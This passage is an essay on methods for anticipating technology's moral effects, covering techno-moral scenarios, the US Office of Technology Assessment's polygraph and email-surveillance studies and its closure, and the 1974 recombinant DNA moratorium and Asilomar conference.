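The simplest method is a checklist, such as the one Palm and Hansson proposed as part of ethical technology assessment. Assessors work closely with developers, compare the technology's expected features with accepted moral principles to find conflicts, and repeat the exercise as the technology takes shape. The list has nine items, including privacy, sustainability, control and power, and the effect on human values. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, likes the idea but finds the method vague about what assessors should learn from developers and how they should analyse it. He also notes that the list omits autonomy, human dignity and informed consent. Adding them would fix that, but any list of accepted principles reflects the morality of its time.

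Swierstra, Marianne Boenink and Dirk Stemerding designed techno-moral scenarios to deal with this weakness. According to 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, they wanted to correct ordinary scenarios, which treat moral questions haphazardly, leave out controversy, and assume that moral beliefs will stay the same while everything else changes. Brey describes the method in three steps, which Glass can illustrate.

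1. **Describe the present moral landscape.** The authors set out the technology and the beliefs, practices and rules that it touches. In 2013, diners in a restaurant expected other people to see them but not to film them, and anyone who wanted to film had to hold up a phone.
2. **Generate the likely controversies.** The authors list the promises made for the technology and the objections to them, then follow the replies, using patterns of argument from past disputes. Glass promises hands-free photographs. Critics object to secret filming. Defenders reply that phones can already film secretly, and critics answer that a raised phone is easy to notice.
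3. **Judge which resolution is most plausible.** Restaurants might ban the glasses, makers might add a recording light, or people might stop expecting not to be filmed. The authors pick an outcome, describe the changed morality, and can repeat the process from there.

*Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, 2011) presents a scenario about medical nanotechnology and experiments on human beings, set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. Brey objects that this method predicts which issues people will argue about, while an ethicist should ask which issues matter. The public may never argue about a harm hidden in complicated software, and some disputes may rest on misunderstandings. He is right about what the method leaves out, but a developer who wants to know how standards might change still needs the prediction.

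Brey's own method, anticipatory technology ethics, has three levels. At the technology level, assessors ask engineers about features that almost any version will share. For example, it was clear early on that any nuclear reactor would produce radioactive waste. The artifact level concerns particular products, such as a smartphone that stores its owner's location. The application level concerns particular uses and users, such as computer games that further isolate people who already have few friends. For products and uses, Brey recommends existing forecasts, expert surveys and round tables, and new studies if those are not enough. Forecasts are therefore most reliable at the technology level, but many value impacts, including the increased isolation of some game players, appear only at the application level.

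Rahwan and colleagues would replace some of this discussion with experiments. In what they call science fiction science, researchers simulate a future technology, assign people to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. The simulation can be as simple as a written description, or it can use mock apps, virtual reality, or a robot boss that a hidden experimenter controls. In their best-known example, the Moral Machine, people around the world made over 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Related surveys found that people wanted driverless cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but wanted their own car to put its passengers first.

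The authors list three ways in which such an experiment can mislead. Participants may be bad at imagining how they would behave, the real technology may turn out differently, and society may have changed by the time it arrives. They therefore recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes and have moderate effects that show up soon. For embryo selection, they would study which traits parents find it acceptable to choose, and they think it would be much harder to study whether people with the rejected traits later face more stigma. But that stigma is the change in values, and participants who spend an hour in a laboratory still hold today's values. The method is therefore best suited to measuring first reactions and less useful for predicting what people will think after ten years.

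### Checks against later events

Researchers have rarely compared any of this work with what happened afterwards. In the clearest comparison, Rahwan and colleagues admit that surveys from about 20 years ago of attitudes to using nanotechnology to boost mental abilities were of little use, because nanotechnology did not develop in that direction. They are more positive about early experiments in which people cooperated less with machines than with other people and thought it acceptable to exploit the machines. Conversational AI has since made the topic important, but that shows only that the researchers chose a good question. Checking their results would require comparing them with how people treat the AI agents they deal with now.

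A scenario about a diet drug may offer the best opportunity for a test. In *Exploring techno-moral change*, Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink (2009) illustrated their method with parts of a scenario on the moral consequences of a future "ObesityPill", and Swierstra and Keulartz (2011) considered how genetic research might change moral debate about obesity. Millions of people now take drugs such as semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy) to lose weight. One could check whether the scenario anticipated today's arguments over effort, blame and who should pay, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The nanotechnology scenario runs to 2030, so it will soon be ready for a similar check.

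### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

Without such tests, the value of the work is open to question. The philosopher Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, argues that much of it relies on sentences that begin with a remote possibility ("if we could stop ageing") and end with a duty that seems to apply today ("then withholding the treatment would be like murder"), as though the possibility were already real. Nordmann thinks this wastes scarce ethical attention and distracts people from technologies that are already changing their lives. He contrasts it with climate change, where people first asked whether the warming trend was real and then what to do about it.

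One of his examples concerns brain implants that let paralysed people spell out words. Their speed rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, the implants might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Two data points cannot support this projection. If the speed rose by the same amount each year, it would reach only about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If it multiplied by 20 every four years, it would pass ordinary speech (roughly 900 letters a minute) by about 2013. Researchers reported 90 characters a minute in 2021, and two teams reported 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023, about half the pace of conversation.

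Nordmann was therefore right to distrust the extrapolation, but the subject was less remote than he suggested. He also gave brain implants that threaten mental privacy as an example of a premature worry, but by 2024 Chile and Colorado had passed legal protections for brain data. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for urging people to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, advice that looks sensible after the AI results at the Mathematical Olympiad. But nobody has come close to stopping ageing, and molecular manufacturing has not brought the abundance some expected. Nordmann's list included some prospects that deserved early attention and some that did not, and his objection gives little help in telling them apart.

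In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) accept that ethicists should not take a technology's promises for granted, and propose tools for judging how plausible those promises are before building an ethical argument on them. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation more directly, on the grounds that it can bring out neglected values, reframe an issue, and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Speculation can have these benefits even when the forecast is wrong, but they are no guide to when to stop speculating.

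Another reply to Nordmann is that even a small chance of a large loss can justify some preparation, as in the messaging example. This does not justify the argument he criticizes, because a small chance supports only a small effort and his targets write as if the chance were 100%. One alternative he mentions is for ethicists to wait until a problem presents itself, as they did with the toxicity of nanoparticles. Waiting gives them better facts but uses up the time when change is easy. His objection is weakest for something like Glass, where the device already existed and only its wide use was hypothetical.

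### Whether later approval settles the matter

Nordmann questions who is entitled to judge the future. People today could appeal to a fixed human nature, which he finds implausible, or to present customs, which may not apply in the future. They could claim to know what is good for their descendants, which is paternalistic, or they could leave the verdict to those descendants. But if later approval were enough, a company could justify any product by getting people so used to it that they stopped objecting.

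Such approval is hard to interpret, as camera glasses show. Snap released Spectacles in 2016, and a philosopher writing for the Prindle Institute expected them to cause much less concern than Google Glass. She asked whether this would be for morally relevant reasons or because people had grown comfortable with being watched. Spectacles had a light that showed when they were recording, which addresses the complaint about secret filming but not the one about ending up on the internet.

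A survey could separate the two explanations by describing the 2013 version of Glass to people today and asking whether they object to it. Suppose that 70% of people objected to Glass in 2013 and 30% object to the camera glasses now on sale (both figures are invented). If about 70% of people today object to the 2013 device, the standard has not changed and the product has improved. If only 30% do, the standard has changed.

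Even then, the survey cannot show whether the move was an improvement. Dewey, whom van de Poel and Kudina quote, wrote that the fact that something is desired "only raises the question of its desirability". Their account suggests a better test, which is whether the new standard solves the problem that prompted it, including for the people it disadvantages. Many people in 1960 disapproved of the changes in sexual behaviour that the contraceptive pill would bring. Later approval is good evidence of improvement here, because women gained control over when to have children and could still decline the pill. It is weaker evidence in the case of personal data tracking, another of Rahwan and colleagues' examples, because people who see no practical way to refuse may just be resigned to it.

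People before the change do not know what it is like to live with the technology, and people long after it may not remember what they lost. An assessor can reduce this forgetting with little effort by recording, before release, what people object to and why. Later users can then check whether anyone answered the objections or people just forgot them.

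## The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, and stopped funding it in 1995. The OTA worked directly for Congress, which could pass laws, fund research and summon witnesses, whereas most of the methods for anticipating moral change came from academics, whom no government or company had to listen to. The OTA produced about 750 publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. They included full assessments, background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings.

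### From early warning to advice on request

The idea came from Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science and worried about technology's effects on the environment. He wanted a body that would monitor new technologies and alert Congress to possible harm. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) describes how Congress made the plan more modest. Critics suspected that it was a plan for regulation and called it "technology arrestment". Many members of Congress were more concerned that they relied on the president's experts for advice about programmes those same experts wanted to run. Daddario and his allies began to stress this dependence, and in 1972 the House passed the bill by 256 votes to 118.

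Just before the vote, Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, persuaded the House to fill the board that would control the office with members of Congress. The draft had given four of the seats to members of the public chosen by the president. The final law provided for six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber, plus the director, who could not vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. Ordinary members of Congress could not request a study, but a committee chair could, either on their own behalf or for the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board.

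The law also set up a council of outside experts, but the board soon sidelined it. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chair, wanted a study of generic drugs to settle a dispute in his subcommittee, and the board approved it rather than wait a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman resigned in 1975. OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priority topics and left after about a year. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, surveyed the committees each year about what they needed.

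OTA worked for people who could act on its findings, but they usually asked about a technology only once they were already arguing about it. By then its effects were often visible, so OTA could give little early warning.

### How a study worked

For each study, OTA's staff recruited an advisory panel of experts and interested parties who disagreed. The panel for a 1983 review of lie detectors included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official, and two psychologists who favoured rival methods of questioning. The panel gave advice, but OTA alone was responsible for what it published. Its reports set out options for Congress without recommending any. This made a report useful to members of Congress on either side, and harder for the losing side to dismiss as partisan.

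A full study could take 18 months or more, though OTA also supplied shorter memoranda, briefings and testimony. From 1985 Congress capped the staff at 143 employees, and contractors did much of the specialist work. OTA's own account, *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, puts the staff at about 200, two-thirds of them researchers. OTA's annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995.

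### Lie detectors at work

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In February 1983 Jack Brooks, by then chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, and the committee's senior Republican asked OTA whether the evidence showed that polygraph tests worked. The Reagan administration wanted to use the tests more widely to screen federal employees with access to secrets and to investigate leaks. OTA replied nine months later with *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983).

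The reviewers found 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards, almost all about criminal investigations. Across these studies, polygraph tests correctly identified from about 35% to 100% of guilty people. The reviewers concluded that in criminal cases the polygraph did better than chance but made significant errors. They found only four studies relevant to screening employees, all with serious limitations.

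They also explained why screening would produce many false accusations even if the test were very good. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and the test is 99% accurate. For every 1,000 employees tested, it would probably catch the leaker but also flag about ten innocent people, so about ten in every eleven people flagged would be innocent. Most of the warnings from Britain's horizon scanning centre were wrong for the same reason.

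Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act in 1988. *Legal Trends and the Lie Detector* (1988) explains that the Act barred most private employers from testing job applicants, and from testing current employees without reasonable suspicion of involvement in a theft or similar loss. The Act exempted federal, state and local government, so it did not protect the federal employees the committee had asked about.

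OTA's finding helped the campaign for the law, and supporters quoted its conclusion on screening. But the campaign was much older than the report. The American Polygraph Association (1988), the trade body for examiners, attributed the act to more than 25 years of bills and hearings. Brooks's committee had already decided in 1965, and again in 1976, that the evidence for the polygraph was inadequate, and OTA supported that objection with better evidence.

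The warning also came long after polygraph use had become widespread. Polygraph techniques were almost 80 years old, and examiners were giving an estimated one million or more tests a year, about 300,000 of them for employers. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989) put the reduction from the ban on employers' tests at 85% of all tests. That is inconsistent with the earlier figures, which imply that fewer than a third of tests were for employers. The effect was still probably large. Although the polygraph was widely used, it was not deeply entrenched, because employers could go back to interviews and references without rebuilding anything.

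### Email before most people had it

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985) dealt with a newer technology. A House subcommittee on civil liberties and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs had requested the report. The main federal wiretap law dated from 1968, when surveillance mostly meant tapping a telephone or hiding a microphone, and it did not cover data sent between computers.

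OTA sent questions to 142 parts of the federal government. Thirty-five were using or planning to use electronic surveillance, including six that listed monitoring or intercepting email. Agencies also reported 85 computerised record systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence, with about 288 million records on 114 million people. None of the systems' operators supplied the statistics OTA had requested on how complete and accurate the records were.

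The researchers identified five points at which someone could intercept an email: on the sender's terminal or files, in transit, in the recipient's mailbox, when the recipient printed it, and in the provider's own files. The law gave little or no protection at most of these points. The researchers wrote that Congress could leave the matter to the courts or give email the same protection as a first-class letter. It could also set up a data protection board to oversee how agencies used databases for surveillance.

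A year later Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which extended the wiretap law to email and other data and added rules on stored messages. But OTA did not prompt the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), traces it to a letter Senator Patrick Leahy sent to the attorney general in 1984. Leahy and his allies introduced the first version on 19 September 1985, before OTA published its study in October.

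The study may still have helped. The committee quoted the study's finding that legal protections for email were "weak, ambiguous, or non-existent". Robert Kastenmeier, who introduced the House version, chaired the subcommittee that had requested the study, so he may have known its findings before publication. Congress did not create the data protection board.

The lead time was much better than for the polygraph. Businesses were already using email widely and cellular phones were on sale, but fewer than a million Americans had a cellular subscription, and most households did not get email until the 1990s or later. For most future users, the warning came about ten years early. The assessors' task was also easier than predicting how privacy itself would change, because they could ask whether a protection people already expected for letters covered the new technology.

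Even this early rule later needed correcting. In 1986, when providers often kept copies of messages for about three months, the act required a warrant for messages stored for up to 180 days but set a lower standard for older ones. Once people kept years of email online, the lower standard applied to much of their correspondence. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government needed a warrant for older messages too.

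### The missile defence paper

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles that critics nicknamed Star Wars. In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter that was sceptical of the plan, and the Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned its technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three other analysts to review it. They praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it, and he refused the Pentagon's request.

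The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the reviewers "unsympathetic to strategic defense". It accused some OTA staff of putting the political goal of discrediting the programme ahead of balanced analysis, and of disclosing sensitive information. The administration also charged OTA with exposing defence secrets, but Kunkle writes that the charges did not hold up. OTA could refuse the Pentagon partly because the change Jack Brooks had made in 1972 left the president with no appointees on its board, so the Pentagon could not give it orders.

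Kunkle's further claim that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects afterwards seems overstated. OTA's surveillance study came out the next year, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was still attacking the office's work on missile defence. The same year, an Associated Press headline called the office a "nonpartisan player".

### Speed, ethics and the public

The most frequent complaint about the OTA was probably that it was slow, and both supporters and opponents made it. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Committee on Science, said in 2001 that its reports often came well after Congress had made its decisions. A frontier AI developer can now release several generations of models in 18 months.

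The polygraph and surveillance reports were more timely than Walker's description suggests. The polygraph review took nine months and came out nearly five years before the law. The surveillance study came out a few weeks after the first version of the privacy bill, but it was available for a year of hearings and redrafting. But these are two of OTA's better-known successes, so they are a poor guide to its usual speed.

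Richard Sclove, in a Wilson Center report that the Congressional Research Service summarises, criticised OTA for treating ethical and social implications inconsistently. He also thought it failed to explain how one technology could set off further social and technical changes, as the car did. OTA's polygraph and surveillance reports support the charge of inconsistency. OTA left privacy, ethics and employee morale out of the polygraph review because the committee had asked only about scientific validity, but it focused the surveillance study on civil liberties because the committees wanted to know about them. An effect on values was likely to get attention only if a powerful member of Congress had already thought of it.

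Sclove also complained that OTA never found a way to include the informed views of laypeople, as the Danes did with their consensus conferences. Some former staff rejected this criticism, and one called it "outrageous". Fred Wood, who directed the polygraph and surveillance projects, described participation by organised groups as a bedrock principle but admitted it could fall short of full balance. Such groups can represent many people, but they may not share the concerns of those they speak for. The polygraph panel included a union official to speak for employees, but nobody who was there as an ordinary job applicant.

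A deeper objection is that OTA's neutral style hid value judgements. Choosing which effects to study, such as leaving privacy out of a report on lie detectors, is a choice about what matters. But neutral facts can also make a value question easier to see. Members of Congress who heard only that a test was 99% accurate might have approved it without much thought. Once they knew that it would flag ten innocent people for each leaker, they had to ask whether that was acceptable. OTA could reasonably leave that judgement to elected politicians, but it should have described the main moral objections, even when a committee asked only about the science.

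### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 and planned to cut Congress's own costs. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, argued that OTA duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). He suggested that the National Academies or private contractors could also do OTA's work, though he praised its staff and acknowledged its "invaluable service".

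The agencies overlapped but did different jobs. GAO mainly evaluated programmes that were already running, and the Congressional Research Service gave quick answers on current legislation. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to handing OTA's work to the research service, which used quite different methods, and thought the merger would harm the service. Neither agency later produced technology assessments on a scale close to OTA's, so duplication is the weakest explanation.

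Erica Goldman, who studied OTA's archives for the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), argues that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. She applies a test from David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice shapes decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Roughly, the advice must bear on a decision someone faces, be technically sound, and come from a process that people with different interests consider fair. Goldman thinks OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient.

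"Never" is too strong, since the Senate Judiciary Committee used the surveillance study to argue for its bill, but she is probably right about Congress as a whole. Most members could not request a study, so they had little reason to defend the office. The Washington Examiner's *Restoring Congress's Brain* says it is difficult to name more than a few reports that clearly influenced legislation. A former staffer quoted there said OTA tended to deal with "termites-in-the-basement problems" rather than "wolf-at-the-door problems".

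Early warnings are nearly always about problems that develop slowly and don't yet seem urgent. An office could make its work more salient by studying only bills that Congress was about to vote on, but by then many of the technologies would be in wide use. Cash and colleagues reported a similar trade-off among salience, credibility and legitimacy, in which most efforts to improve one weakened the others.

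Partisan hostility also played a part. Conservatives had accused OTA of liberal bias since at least 1980, and the missile defence paper made this worse. But two Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, supported a plan to move a smaller OTA into the Congressional Research Service and cut its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The plan did not become law.

The change of party control and the drive to cut costs explain why OTA closed in 1995 rather than ten years earlier. The shortage of users doesn't explain the timing, because the limits on who could request a study had been there from the start, but it helps explain why OTA had too few defenders when the cuts came.

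### GAO and the bill of 2026

GAO took on some of OTA's work. Its pilot study, published in 2002, examined the use of fingerprints and other biometric data at US borders, including the implications for privacy and civil liberties. By the end of 2019 it had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team of 49 people, with plans to expand to as many as 140. Washington Monthly reports, however, that the team's analysis of semiconductors arrived late in the drafting of the CHIPS and Science Act, a major law on chip manufacturing, and that the team's own director thought its influence was probably limited.

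One of the 16 assessments, from 2018, was about artificial intelligence, and GAO later studied AI in medicine and generative AI. GAO published its assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment in April 2025, almost two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. The assessment covered worker displacement, false information, privacy and bias. By the time it was published, hundreds of millions of people were using generative AI systems.

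Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could revive OTA just by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. One sponsor, Don Beyer, said the office would give Congress "a crucial internal source of expertise and counsel" on subjects such as AI and cybersecurity (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

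Will (2026) explains in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It would also report on emerging trends and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year.

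Quick answers would address the complaint about speed and might win the office more users. But members will mostly ask about matters already before them, so early warning would depend on the reports about emerging trends, which need time and money. The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, less than a third of OTA's 1995 budget even before adjusting for inflation. Similar bills failed in earlier Congresses. The sponsors introduced this one about two months before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and they will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass by then.

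## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference

Congress usually asked OTA about technologies that people were already using. By contrast, the biologists who developed recombinant DNA, a technique for joining DNA from different organisms, stopped some of their own experiments in 1974, eight years before the technique's first drug, human insulin, went on sale. In February 1975 they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California. People have since cited the episode as a model for developers who want to pause their own work.

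### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

The first warning came in June 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a planned experiment at a summer course. She intended to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread cancer-causing genes. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found a much simpler way to join DNA. Mertz made the hybrid molecules but destroyed them in a steam steriliser instead of putting them into bacteria.

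In March 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) got *E. coli* to copy DNA that they had joined from two bacterial sources. By October they and Berg's student John Morrow had done the same with frog DNA. *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) reports that scientists kept telephoning Berg for materials, often for what he called "some kind of horror experiment" whose dangers they had not considered.

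On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxin genes or new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

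### Matching precautions to the estimated hazard

The Asilomar conference took place from 24 to 27 February 1975. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, including 21 from the press. James Watson, who had signed the letter and regretted it, wanted to end the pause with or without rules. The discussion stalled until the last evening, when a group of lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. The organisers wrote a proposal overnight, and the participants debated it in the morning and voted by show of hands.

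The main principle in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that containment should be as strict as the estimated hazard required. The paper set out four levels of containment, each adding precautions to the one before.

| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
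| Low | Putting frog DNA into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, cabinets to contain droplets |
| Moderate | Putting unidentified pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making a very dangerous human pathogen resistant to another antibiotic | Air locks, showers, treatment of all air and waste |

They advised against some experiments altogether, including any with toxin genes.

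The weakened bacteria were strains not expected to survive outside a laboratory. Suppose that bacteria escape in one experiment in 100 and that a weakened strain has one chance in 10,000 of surviving outside (both figures are invented). If the two failures are independent, bacteria would escape and survive in only one experiment in a million. Participants could therefore agree on barriers while disagreeing about how dangerous the bacteria were. The organisers admitted that early estimates of the hazard would be "difficult and intuitive", so they recommended starting with strict rules and revising them later.

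NIH adopted interim rules the next day and issued official guidelines on 23 June 1976. By February 1978 Berg had counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, which made bacteria less likely to produce anything from those genes. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level in January 1980, and made the rules voluntary in 1981. The decision to impose the rules was corrigible in Collingridge's terms, since NIH found and removed the excess caution within about five years.

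### Why the pause held

The 1974 letter had no legal force, but scientists around the world followed it. Clark (2025) points out in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments. These laboratories also relied on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory supplied the enzyme that cut the DNA, and scientists who telephoned Berg for materials had to tell him what they were planning. NIH also paid for much of the work, which gave it the funder's control that Parson describes in *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

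Most researchers gave up fairly little by complying. Some did set aside work they cared about (David Baltimore stopped his studies of polio), but the letter covered only two types of experiment and the pause lasted seven months. Watson had suggested announcing the follow-up meeting in the letter, partly to limit the delay.

It also mattered that the main competitors signed the 1974 letter together, because each laboratory then had less reason to fear losing its lead by pausing. Berg's group had held back alone in 1971, and Cohen and Boyer then used Mertz and Davis's method to become the first to copy joined DNA in bacteria. The patent office later recognised Cohen and Boyer as the inventors.

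### What the organisers left out

Baltimore told participants at the opening session that they would not discuss genetically modifying humans or military uses of the technique. He thought the ethics and politics of modifying people could obscure the technical discussion. Many people thought an international treaty had largely settled the question of weapons, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

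The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the organisers mainly invited people who did this research or could help assess its hazards. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who had taught Mertz about the ethics of genetic engineering at MIT. When he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the direction of research, they left him out. One of the lawyers, Alex Capron, told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", which he considered a decision for society.

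People had been raising these questions for years. When James Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith announced in November 1969 that they had isolated a single gene, they warned that the public needed to know about the possible harms of manipulating human genes. Signer had written that poor and marginalised people might bear the risks. Mertz came to think that society should decide whether to use such discoveries, and gave up recombinant DNA research.

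### The patent

The agenda also left out commercial ownership. In 1974 a *New York Times* article about Morrow's frog experiment suggested that bacteria might make insulin for people with diabetes. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's technology licences, read it and persuaded Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen submitted the paperwork to the university on 24 June, a month before he signed the letter calling for a pause, and Stanford applied for the patent in November.

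Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the experiments, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. In January 1975 Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that NIH had mostly funded. Berg knew about the patent application, but worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Helling asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, and Cohen refused to talk. Cohen had written in a letter that he would gain nothing personally, and that any income should go to the university rather than to private companies. Cobb thinks that if the other participants had learned of the patent, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

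In April 1976 Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech to sell drugs made by bacteria. When scientists criticised the patent that June, Cohen replied that Stanford would require companies using it to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that this requirement controlled the race to make insulin. In early 1977 researchers at UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene with a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results after they discovered the breach, but eventually destroyed the clones. Someone who observed Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

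Genentech legally avoided the guidelines, which mainly covered natural DNA, by building an insulin gene from chemicals. Its scientists announced in 1978 that bacteria had produced human insulin, and its shares doubled in value when they went on sale in October 1980. The effects on scientists' relationships were harder to measure. David Martin, a microbiologist at UCSF, complained that "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab" had damaged relations between colleagues. This was a value impact, a change in what scientists owed one another. Some researchers in the same small field also became careless about the rules once there was a fortune to be made, which suggests how much the 1974 pause had depended on low financial stakes.

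A discussion at Asilomar might not have prevented any of this, but Morrow had asked the right question a month before the conference, when Genentech did not yet exist and Stanford could still have withdrawn its application without losing much.

### A managed risk or a lucky gamble

The epidemics that people feared never came. Watson concluded that the moratorium had been "a silly emotional response". Baltimore, many years later, thought that things would have been much worse without it. The pause is defensible even if the hazard was always tiny, because nobody knew that in 1974. Sydney Brenner, one of the conference's organisers, had warned that biological accidents, unlike car crashes, could copy themselves and spread. Researchers could easily make up a seven-month delay, but they might not have been able to recall an engineered germ that had spread around the world.

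Caution also had drawbacks. At an earlier meeting on virus research in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that precautions would delay progress against cancer, and that even five or ten laboratory deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that faster research would save. His argument holds only if an accident would harm just a few people, which was the point in dispute.

The good outcome was arguably luck, because the scientists let most of the work resume based on guesses about the hazard, and containment was sometimes poor. After the 1973 meeting, blood tests showed that everyone in Berg's laboratory had been exposed to SV40, though nobody reported becoming ill. The breach at UCSF did no known harm either. If leaks and broken rules were harmless too, the good outcome is little evidence that the containment worked. The pause was reasonable given what was known in 1974,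 but it is weak evidence that the same method would control a serious hazard.

### The argument over a narrow agenda

The scientists at Asilomar discussed how to do the experiments safely, but not what the technique was for. The historian Charles Weiner objected that they had concentrated "on the means, not the ends", as quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that such self-regulation preserves scientists' freedom in the short run but eventually breeds distrust.

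The public had less reason than the scientists to treat recombinant DNA and human modification as separate subjects. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, people had been arguing about remaking human beings since the 1960s, and often saw recombinant DNA as the start of it. At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, protesters chanted "we will not be cloned". By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, though none became law. Keeping human modification off the agenda in 1975 had only postponed that argument. Scientists faced it again after the invention of CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool. According to *Trust in Science*, they responded much as they had in the 1970s, by publishing a call for a ban and then holding a conference.

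Baltimore's defence of the narrow agenda is still strong. The participants had three and a half days and nearly failed to agree even about safety. If they had also had to settle eugenics, warfare and patents, they might have gone home without any rules. His defence justifies leaving those subjects out of one meeting, but it does not explain why the organisers did not ask anyone else to take them up.

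Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that laypeople could have done part of the work. In 1976 the city council paused some of the research and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and recommended rules close to NIH's, which the city made law. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that regulation around Boston made it possible for companies to operate there, although scientists had feared that local politicians would cripple the field. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. The board's work shows that residents can judge technical safety, but it did not test whether they could agree on the purposes of genetic engineering.

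### The 2025 anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, with a deliberately broad agenda that included weapons, AI and ownership. Artists, social scientists, activists and Indigenous groups joined the biologists. The participants issued no common statement, but published 27 separate "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of attendees. According to Cobb, who took part, human genetic modification again received no real discussion.

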